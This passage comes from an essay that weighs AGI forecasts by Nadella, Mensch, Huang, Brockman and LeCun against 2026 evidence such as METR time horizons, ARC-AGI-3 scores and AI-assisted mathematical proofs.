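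Microsoft also stood to gain from excitement about AGI, which raised the value of its stake in OpenAI. In October 2025 it owned about 27% of the company, worth around $135 billion. But its cloud business would do best if companies everywhere used AI from many suppliers, which is close to the future Nadella recommends. That interest has outlasted the AGI clause and probably explains more of what he says than the clause does.

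### "AGI-pilled"

Nadella has long taken powerful AI more seriously than his phrase "nonsensical benchmark hacking" suggests. In his 2017 book he wrote that people might be "birthing a new species" whose intelligence might have no upper limits. In November 2025 he told Patel that Microsoft would build a "world-class superintelligence team" and prepare for "the next five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" it would need. Hassabis thought AGI might need one or two. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI, but Nadella's number still implies a long wait unless the breakthroughs come quickly.

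Nadella's emphasis changed during 2026. At Davos in January, he warned that AI could become a speculative bubble unless its use spread beyond big technology companies and rich countries (The Irish Times, *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns*, 2026). By September, he was saying that superintelligence must stay under human control (Compton, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*, 2026).

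Then in November Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that AGI is coming and will change everything. He limited this to the economy and politics. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), quoting The Verge, reports that he described a model that learns from everything it sees and could become a healthcare company, a financial company or even the government. He said nobody could win a democratic election if all human skill ended up inside one company's model.

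A year earlier, Patel had described almost the same thing to Nadella: a single model that learns every job in the economy and improves as it goes. Nadella agreed that this would be "game set match" but didn't expect it, because customers were using several models and the number was growing. In November 2026 he still wasn't predicting it, but he now treated it as a real danger that had to be prevented. That danger depends on AI abilities he had previously seemed reluctant to discuss.

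Nadella also had a new competitive reason to bring up the risk of a monopoly on intelligence, which would be very bad for Microsoft as well as bad for democracy. Anthropic had just released more office products, which compete with Microsoft's own, and he was answering questions about them when he warned that everyone might end up as "some affiliate of Anthropic".

### Mensch and the working time of agents

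Mensch's best-known argument, that belief in AGI resembles belief in God, is weak. Some people do talk about AGI in a religious way, but that doesn't make the idea itself religious. OpenAI's definition concerns paid work, and considering whether a machine will do most of it requires no religious belief.

In June 2025 he gave a more practical version. He called AGI "a marketing move" and suggested that a better measure of progress was how long an agent could work reliably. METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI models, had been measuring something similar. Its method, described in the March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, works as follows:

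1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds of work to many hours.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people.
5. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

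The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *k* says how quickly success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon when METR first estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
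| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 14.5 hours |

That is an increase of more than 170 times in three years, or a doubling about every five months. The last model's figure is very uncertain, with a range of 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and at about that length these tasks stop being useful for comparing good models.

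A time horizon isn't quite what Mensch asked for, because it measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. An agent might finish five hours of human work in 20 minutes. More importantly, few employers would call an agent reliable if it failed half the time.

METR also publishes horizons for an 80% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Putting both figures into the formula gives a *k* of about 0.58, which implies a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% reliability and about 7 seconds at 99%. The 7-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, since the curve isn't accurate that far out and some failures come from badly specified tasks. But it shows how much the horizon depends on what counts as "reliably", and why a company might find agents disappointing even as the headline figure doubles.

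Still, Mensch's measure has mostly helped the people he disagreed with. Time horizons have become some of the most cited evidence for short timelines, because anyone can extend the trend line to estimate when it will reach a month or a year. The data fit well with his point that progress comes gradually, with no single moment when AGI arrives, but fit less well with his suggestion that talk of AGI was mostly marketing, since AI systems' abilities really were improving very fast.

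In 2024 he predicted that workers would have to retrain in about two years. By April 2026, that had proved roughly right for programmers, many of whom had moved from writing code to directing agents, but too early for most other workers.

### Mistral's position

Mensch has commercial reasons for his view as well. If one company is about to build a machine that can do everything, Mistral, a much smaller competitor in Paris, has little future, and its customers might as well wait. There is room for several suppliers if AI is a set of useful tools that improve every year. Mistral's first funding round raised $113 million, Hogg reports, which was a lot for a month-old company but very little compared with what the American companies were spending.

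Mistral also sells independence from those companies. Mensch argued in 2024 that it wasn't safe to let American competitors set the rules for AI and that Europe needed a champion of its own. He took the same message to the India AI summit in February 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, he promoted open-source AI, national control over digital technology and decentralized deployment, and called India a possible leader in the next phase. His argument about who should own AI doesn't depend on a long AGI timeline, since a country that expected AGI in three years would have more reason to want its own supplier.

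Mensch also had a financial incentive to promote AGI. Investors were rushing to fund Mistral because they were excited about AI, and he could easily have promised them AGI to raise more money. He called AGI marketing instead, which counts slightly in his favor.

### Whether they avoided being scored

Critics can reasonably complain that rejecting the term is safe, because Nadella and Mensch can't miss a date as Musk did. Their lack of a failed prediction therefore doesn't show that they have better judgment than he does.

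Both men can be defended on the grounds that they offered something measurable in place of AGI. This defense works better for Nadella than for Mensch. Nadella gave a number, 10% growth, and later a rough period of 20 to 25 years, which together come close to a forecast. But he said he would "love" to see the change happen that fast, which is a hope, and he never said how likely he thought it was. He could make it a forecast by giving the probability that world growth will average at least 10% over some three-year period before 2047.

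Mensch proposed measuring how long an agent can work, but he didn't say how long that would be by 2026 or how long would be enough to matter. An agent that worked reliably for a year might do nearly everything that people mean by AGI, and he could still decline to call it that. His measure is more useful than Nadella's for following what AI can do now, because it shows progress within months, while Nadella's could take decades. But choosing a useful measure isn't the same as making a forecast, and neither man has earned credit for predicting the rapid progress that Mensch's measure recorded.

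## Whether AGI arrived in 2026

If AGI arrived in 2026, Hassabis, LeCun and Ng all overestimated how long it would take. In September 2026, two prominent executives said it was already here. One of them, Jensen Huang, had been saying so since March.

### Huang's two declarations

Huang made the first declaration on Lex Fridman's podcast. As Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and asked whether this might happen in the next 5 to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He then qualified this by noting that Fridman had asked for a billion dollars but "didn't say forever".

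The hedge makes the definition much less interesting, because one app that catches on for a month could produce a brief billion-dollar valuation, while keeping a company valuable for ten years takes planning, judgment about people and recovery from mistakes. Later in the podcast, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". He wasn't contradicting himself, since hardly any person could build Nvidia either, but his standard for AGI was clearly low.

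AI had not yet met even that standard, though it might. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said the billion-dollar company would remain "a hypothetical" until somebody built one with AI (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

Huang declared the arrival of AGI for a second time on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, this time without giving a definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe's chief had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang's post also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips that had trained Astra and the 400,000 more to come.

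Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips. Huang could still be right, but his post can't be checked without a definition of AGI. He was also judging his own forecast, made in November 2023, of human-level test results within five years. Less than two weeks before the post, he had told investors that AGI was a senseless goal, according to TechSpot.

### What OpenAI said

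Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful. At the press briefing for Astra, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He ended the briefing with the greeting in that headline. Fortune (2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thought it had come in pieces. He said only that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

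OpenAI didn't make the claim, though some headlines credited it to the company. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman noted that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack article that Siegler quotes. OpenAI's official account listed Astra's benchmark results, and The Next Web found that it did not use the word "AGI".

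Altman had told TIME in August, weeks before Astra's release, that OpenAI had not yet reached AGI, and he presumably knew by then what the model could do. His statement is better evidence of how the company saw Astra than Brockman's farewell to reporters. But Altman's comments on AGI have not been very consistent. According to Gizmodo, he had called AGI "not a super useful term" earlier in 2026, and in July had said that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

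In April, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause from their contract, along with the expert panel that would have had to verify any claim by OpenAI that AGI had arrived. Anyone at OpenAI could then make that claim without affecting the contract.

### The common-sense case

None of this shows that Huang and Brockman were wrong. The best argument for their view starts from how people judge each other. People decide that a new colleague is intelligent after talking to her and watching her solve a few hard problems. They assume she has the other human abilities without asking her to demonstrate each one.

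Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks applied this reasoning to LLMs in 2026. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they look for increasingly demanding evidence instead of one decisive test. The first level requires literacy and adequate conversation. The second, expert level requires winning Olympiad gold medals, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasoning competently about creative and practical matters. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four scholars conclude that the leading LLMs already meet the first two levels. Few people have ever met the third, so it would be odd to require it of a machine before calling it generally intelligent.

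The case is strongest for problems that a person could solve at a desk with pen and paper. Astra was better than almost everyone at these. It helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240. Somebody shown such a system in 2016 might well have called it AGI, and Vinyals has admitted he probably would have. If Chen and his colleagues are right, some systems before Astra were AGI, and Hassabis's estimate of "five to ten years" was already too long when he gave it at Davos.

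The argument is weakest where the observer assumes the rest. That assumption works for people because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who can win a mathematics Olympiad can almost always remember last week's meeting and learn a new office system without much help. An LLM may manage the first and fail at the others, so a few brilliant performances reveal less about it than they would about a person. Still, knowing that a machine learned by predicting text doesn't tell anyone what it can do. So some critics seem to go too far when they call the comparison invalid because engineers built LLMs and know the principle they work on, which isn't true of the human mind.

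Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave Roytburg an everyday example of the gap. He asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". A well-educated adult wouldn't need that supervision. But critics can also expect too much of a well-educated adult. Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage listed ten things that such a person can supposedly do, including writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

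### Ten faculties and no scores

A fairer approach would be to test many abilities separately and compare the results with those of ordinary people. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out how to do this while working at Google DeepMind. They divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once. Their test has three steps:

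1. Give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Developers must not have seen the tasks, and an outside party checks the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what share of those people the AI beats.

The result is a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of a single score. Kahn understands the researchers to be suggesting that AGI would have to match the median person on all ten faculties. If people's scores on the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰) would be above the median on all of them. In reality, people who do well on one usually do well on others. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the share would be one in eleven. Most people would therefore fail this test of "human-level" intelligence, which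 suggests that a large shortfall on one faculty should count against an AI system but a small one shouldn't count for much.

The paper can't show whether AGI has arrived, because Burnell and colleagues scored no real system and presented only hypothetical profiles. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate and find large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes to outsiders who could help fill the gaps.

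The closest thing to an overall score comes from *A Definition of AGI*, by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that included Yoshua Bengio. It also uses ten areas of cognition, with a well-educated adult as the standard. GPT-5 scored 57%. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the score is little use for judging those of December 2026.

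### Learning a game without the rules

ARC-AGI-3 is more up to date and covers learning, one of the faculties with the weakest tests. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The benchmark consists of small video games. According to 凤凰网, each has a grid of 64 by 64 squares, a few buttons and at least six levels. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The first level might take five moves and the sixth fifty.

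To do well on ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan. Its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among players who finished it.

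The reported human score of 100% means that people can solve every game, not that each person solves them all or does so quickly. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The table combines scores from three ARC Prize pages: the one about Astra, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

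| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
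| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Three companies' scores rose from almost nothing to nearly perfect within the year. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won, but Astra, with OpenAI's memory features, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Progress wasn't universal, though. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and 81.7% on the second but only 2.55% on the third. High scores on static puzzles evidently don't guarantee that a model can learn an interactive game. High scores on these games may not carry over well to other tasks either.

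### Why the same model got 62.7% and 99.9%

A model's harness is the software around it that controls which tools it can use and what information it can retain. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness plain so that every company's model is tested under the same conditions.

When OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly, it found two problems with the official setup. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting text, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

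Memory made a bigger difference to Astra's score than the amount of reasoning did. With OpenAI's features on and reasoning off, Astra scored 96.7%, compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum reasoning. Press coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the first score used OpenAI's features and the second used the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage and gives the fair comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase in about two months.

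Which score matters depends on the question. The Decoder notes that ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test the model alone, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness. Astra fell short of that standard. But a person who forgot her own reasoning after every move would also play badly, and that wouldn't mean she couldn't learn. OpenAI uses the same memory features in its ordinary products and didn't design them for these games. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system too, although they admit this is a little like calling someone more intelligent because she has a calculator. Retaining earlier reasoning seems closer to ordinary memory than to using a calculator, so the higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do.

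Some harnesses do help in more specialized ways. Nvidia gave Claude Opus 5 a lasting memory and a supervisor that stepped in when the model was repeating itself without making progress, and the model went from about 30% to clearing every level. But François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration games, and that clearing them isn't the same as a perfect score on the benchmark, 凤凰网 reports.

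The November scores are similarly uncertain. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both its standard harness and companies' own memory features, but doesn't show which each model used. It lists Astra at 99.95%, in line with the higher of Astra's two scores, so the other near-perfect results probably also relied on companies' memory features.

Even the higher score isn't evidence of the continual learning Hassabis wants, because playing the games didn't change the model. The games are also still much simpler than a job. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". That verdict is reasonable, and it is more credible because the foundation would have gained a lot of attention by saying the opposite.

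### Three definitions against the evidence

The evidence on paid work is thinner and mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's 18.1% on AutomationBench, though it still failed most of the tasks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reports that the launch left out one of OpenAI's own tests of economically valuable work. According to The Next Web, the research firm Artificial Analysis ran a test weighted by economic value and found that Astra scored roughly 80 Elo points below its predecessor. A gap of that size means the older model would win about 61% of direct comparisons. None of these tests cover physical work such as nursing, building and cleaning, which makes up a great deal of paid work.

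Investors didn't behave as if AGI had arrived either. Halperin expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add about one point to interest rates after inflation, so if investors really believed in 10% growth, the effect on rates should be easy to see. Those rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but he saw little change after Astra. Interest rates are evidence about expected growth, though, and investors could be slow to recognize AGI or doubt that it would make the economy grow much faster.

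The table compares three definitions of AGI with the state of AI in December 2026. A skeptic counts as refuted only if AI meets the definition he was using. Nadella and Mensch would not be refuted under any of the three, because they gave no date.

| What AGI must do | Position in December 2026 | Whose forecasts would fail if AI had met it | Whose would stand | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
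| Most paid work, better than people | Probably not met, though AI does a lot of programming | Karpathy's decade | Hassabis, Ng, Li, LeCun | Whether scores on computer tasks predict performance in real jobs |
| Everything the human mind can do | Not shown. AI learns simple games as efficiently as people, but several faculties lack good tests | Karpathy, Li, Ng and, unless he still requires physical skill, Hassabis | LeCun, who also expects machines to handle physical work | Whether strong results in some areas justify assuming the rest, and whether memory software counts as part of the AI |
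| Any human task, including physical ones | Not met | All five, including LeCun | None that gave a date | Very little, since neither Huang nor Brockman claimed this |

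## What the skeptics said AI could not do

Most of the predicted AGI dates haven't arrived, but anyone can check a claim that AI can't do something. LeCun made more of these claims than the other skeptics, and made them more bluntly. His claims are probably the best evidence so far on whether he understood LLMs better than the people selling them.

LeCun made his January 2024 remarks on saturation and video on a Davos panel (World Economic Forum, *The expanding universe of generative models*). He discussed reasoning, planning and memory with Lex Fridman that March (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The line about generative prediction is from slides he showed at Harvard on 28 March. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* quotes the comparison with a cat, and Brown University (2026) quotes the remark about helplessness.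 At a Paris conference that July, he listed what was still missing (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

| When | What he said | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Of the LLM approach: "There's no question it is saturating" | Continued fast progress |
| January 2024 | Of training AI to predict video: "that doesn't work either" | A good video predictor |
| March 2024 | Of LLMs: "They can't really reason and they certainly can't plan" | Hard proofs, long projects |
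| March 2024 | Of LLMs: "They don't really have persistent memory" | A model that keeps what it learns |
| March 2024 | "Generative prediction only works for text and other discrete modalities" | Success with images or video |
| October 2024 | "Existing systems don't understand the world as well as a housecat" | Unclear |
| April 2026 | AI is "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" | A robot doing useful work |
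| July 2026 | There are no level-five cars or domestic robots, and machines can't do what a 10-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do" | Any of these |

He hedged the March 2024 remarks a little, telling Fridman that LLMs might manage some of this, but only "in a very primitive way". Evidence that LLMs reason or plan would therefore contradict him only if they do it well.

### Reasoning

LeCun's position on reasoning was still defensible in the summer of 2026. By July an AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about which polynomial formulas have an inverse, by finding a counterexample. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg says this mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", which are hard for people to check alone. The article adds that AI models couldn't yet give reliable step-by-step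 proofs. LeCun could have accepted the result without changing his position, because searching quickly through many cases isn't what most people mean by reasoning.

The argument lasted about two months. In September OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing water and air can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In November Levent Alpoge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out and had been open since 1859.

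In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. AI as a whole therefore relied on counterexamples no more than people did, although Blumberg's point about polynomials was fair for one result.

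People helped with some of this. Alpoge wrote that he guided Claude through the Riemann proof until "Claude began to leave me in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). We therefore can't tell from the proof what Claude would have done alone. But Claude's involvement was new, while mathematicians had been helping each other with the problem for 167 years.

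On 10 November, the physicists checking OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, another Millennium problem, published it with a part still missing, according to Lausson (2026) in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. People had posed all the famous problems, so Hassabis's demand that an AGI invent a great conjecture remains unmet. Neither point helps LeCun much, because nearly every mathematician in history failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis and never posed a problem as good, and nobody concludes from this that they couldn't reason.

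LeCun was closer to the truth about the models available in March 2024, which made elementary mistakes in long calculations. But he was wrong to treat this as a lasting property of LLMs, because their reasoning later improved quickly. Todd notes that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

### Planning

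LeCun was more confident about planning, which he said LLMs "certainly" couldn't do. At Davos two months earlier, Ng had described agents that would take an instruction and work for half an hour, browsing web pages and doing research, but he admitted that this was "not totally working right now". By April 2026, Todd reports, the best model's time horizon at 80% reliability had reached three hours.

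Some finished projects are far longer than that. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Nobody can read code carefully at that speed, so the agents must have made most of the smaller decisions themselves. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes a similar project at GitHub, where one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of a rebuild of more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

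Doing this requires splitting the job into parts, working out which parts depend on which, and changing the order when something fails. That is planning in the ordinary sense. LeCun uses the word more narrowly, to mean predicting the results of possible actions and picking the best one. It isn't clear whether coding agents do anything like that internally. But LeCun argued that LLMs would accomplish less because they can't plan. If that only means they don't plan in his preferred way, it isn't evidence of what they can or can't accomplish.

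Rewriting a program is unusually easy to plan, though, because the old version shows exactly what the new one has to do, and automatic tests show within minutes whether a piece works. The AI managers of the cafe and shop that Wiblin describes had neither advantage, and they were still struggling in July. LeCun's claim is wrong about software, but it may still be roughly right about projects where nobody finds out for months whether the plan was good.

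### The concession in Seoul

In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun made a partial concession, saying that current AI only replays the knowledge humanity has built up, except in mathematics and software development (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, he added that AI can already prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still can't do many chores that a 10-year-old can do without training.

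He made the concession more than a month before the Riemann proof, while arguing against a slowdown in AI development. Because his argument was that AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, he had every reason to downplay its abilities. He exempted two fields anyway, which suggests he thought the evidence there was too strong to deny.

The exemption for software matters because Amodei expects AI to start speeding up its own development through coding. LeCun could no longer say that AI only repeats what programmers already know, though he could still doubt that better software leads to a machine that understands physical settings such as kitchens.

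According to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), LeCun conceded that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics, which he attributed to the predictability of their sequences. His explanation is less convincing than his concession. Although a routine calculation is predictable, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was so unpredictable that generations of specialists failed to find one. The ease of checking answers better explains AI's success in both fields, and it implies that AI should next improve in other fields with quick, reliable checks, whether or not those fields are predictable.

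The rest of the claim, that AI merely replays knowledge in every other field, is hard to judge. In history or chemistry, new ideas take time to check, and almost any idea resembles something already in print. LeCun would need to say what would count as a new contribution to a field such as economics before anyone could show that AI had made one.

### Whether these are the systems he criticized

LeCun has a possible defense against all of this. He was talking about autoregressive LLMs, and the systems of 2026 add reinforcement learning, search and automatic checking. At CES in January 2025 he limited his denial to "autoregressive LLMs, the type that we know today", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress:

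- pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text
- reinforcement learning
- more computing time before the model answers
- software that lets the model act as an agent

Only pretraining belongs to the plain LLM that LeCun usually described.

The distinction is fair when the claim is about pretraining alone. If LeCun had said in 2024 that a model trained only to predict text, and made to answer immediately, would never prove a famous conjecture, he would probably have been right. Companies added the other three because they helped so much. People who believed in 2024 that bigger text predictors would be enough have also had to change their minds.

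The skeptics' objection would also be fair if the added parts, such as a program that checks proofs, were responsible for nearly all of the success. But the checker only confirms a correct proof, and the model must already be very good at finding one. Suppose a model writes 10,000 proofs and the checker rejects all but one. If a proof has 100 points where the model must choose between two sensible next steps, and only one sequence of choices works, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Choosing at random would almost certainly fail in all 10,000 attempts. To have an even chance of one success, the model has to choose correctly about 91% of the time at each point.

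The defense is weaker for LeCun, who in early 2024 called the problem with LLMs "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Reinforcement learning and checking didn't change the basic design, since the models still write one token at a time. If these additions count as a major redesign, so would almost any improvement, and his claim could never have been proved wrong.

LeCun had also heard about one of the fixes, because he was on the Davos panel where Ng proposed it. Ng pointed out that LLMs, like people, often get the product of two large numbers wrong if they have to answer immediately, and that people do better with pencil and paper. He proposed giving LLMs a scratchpad and other tools to get past some limits of "purely autoregressive models". When LeCun told Fridman in March that LLMs can't reason, he didn't make an exception for LLMs with a scratchpad.

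If agents with all these additions had still failed at school mathematics in 2026, LeCun would surely have called that a victory, and he'd have been right to, so he can't treat their success as irrelevant.

His remark about saturation is wrong even on the narrow reading. His reason at Davos was that companies were running out of public text. On the same panel, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, said that progress was "definitely not at the plateau", and Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, said the industry wasn't done with scaling. Todd finds that all four drivers, including pretraining, have kept working so far.

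LeCun was right about memory. Software can preserve a model's notes and earlier reasoning, but LLMs themselves still lack continual learning, which Hassabis also considers missing. Gomez said at Davos that nothing a user does will change a finished model, and that was still broadly true in 2026.

Yann LeCun's claim about training on text alone is safer. On 30 November 2026, after the Riemann proof, the Chinese portal 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported him repeating that such training could never produce human-level intelligence. He may well be right, but the leading companies also train their models on images and through trial and error, so his claim does not apply to the systems they are building.

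### Video prediction and Sora

In January 2024, LeCun told the Davos panel that every attempt to predict video at the level of pixels had "failed so far". Sora, which OpenAI unveiled in mid-February, seemed to contradict him. *AI just took another huge step* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Sora makes realistic video from a written description.

OpenAI presented Sora as a step towards a general simulator of the physical world. LeCun replied that modeling the world for action by generating pixels was wasteful and "doomed to failure", according to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead*. Landymore explains in *OpenAI’s Video-Generating AI Is “Doomed to Failure,” Says Meta’s Top AI Scientist* that LeCun objected to the method as a way of understanding the world, not as a way of making videos.

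The distinction between generating a believable video and predicting what will happen is real, and LeCun had partly made it before Sora. A video generator succeeds if it produces one believable film of a dropped glass, but a robot about to knock over a real glass has to predict what that glass will do, or at least the likely possibilities. A plausible invention is no use to the robot if the glass falls differently. In July 2026 LeCun was still saying that generators get around this problem by inventing plausible details.

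But he had also said at Davos that a system able to predict video would probably have "understood something about the underlying nature of the world". Sora's videos weren't strictly predictions, but they showed liquids pouring and people walking well enough that, by his own reasoning, Sora had probably learned something about the world. After its release, he emphasized much more what such systems don't understand.

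His wording also became broader when it should have become narrower. Six weeks after Sora appeared, he wrote on a Harvard slide that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities". The slide was about how machines learn, so he may have meant that such prediction teaches them little in other modalities, but the literal claim was already false. In January 2025 he was still calling video prediction "a completely intractable task" for the techniques behind LLMs, according to the World Economic Forum. Some of those techniques had carried over to video, since Sora uses a transformer, although it doesn't predict one token after another.

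The best evidence for LeCun's view comes from an experiment borrowed from research on babies. Researchers show a system two similar scenes, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball rolling through a wall, and measure its prediction error on each. A system that has learned some physics should make larger errors on the impossible scene. V-JEPA, which predicts summaries instead of pixels, did better on this test than LLMs, according to The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right*. This supports his view that predicting summaries is a good way to learn about objects. It doesn't show that pixel prediction will fail, because a method can be behind for years and then improve, as LLMs did.

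### The cat

It's hard to say what would disprove LeCun's October 2024 comparison of LLMs with cats, because he didn't specify whether understanding means being able to explain things or being able to act on them. An LLM can explain why a cup near the edge of a table might fall, and a cat can move the cup, so which of them understands it better depends on the definition.

Researchers could in principle test the claim by running the same surprise tests on cats and AI systems, since these tests don't require speech. Until somebody does, the claim is more useful as a reminder than as a finding.

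The July 2026 version of the claim, that machines can't do what a cat can do, is much clearer. A cat in a strange house can find its way around, jump onto a shelf it has never seen and avoid the dog. The main robot results of 2026, from a factory and a simulation, don't show anything that adaptable.

### Cars

LeCun said in Seoul, "We do not have fully autonomous level five self-driving cars." Level five, the top grade on the industry's scale, means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's driverless taxis are level four because they operate only in certain areas.

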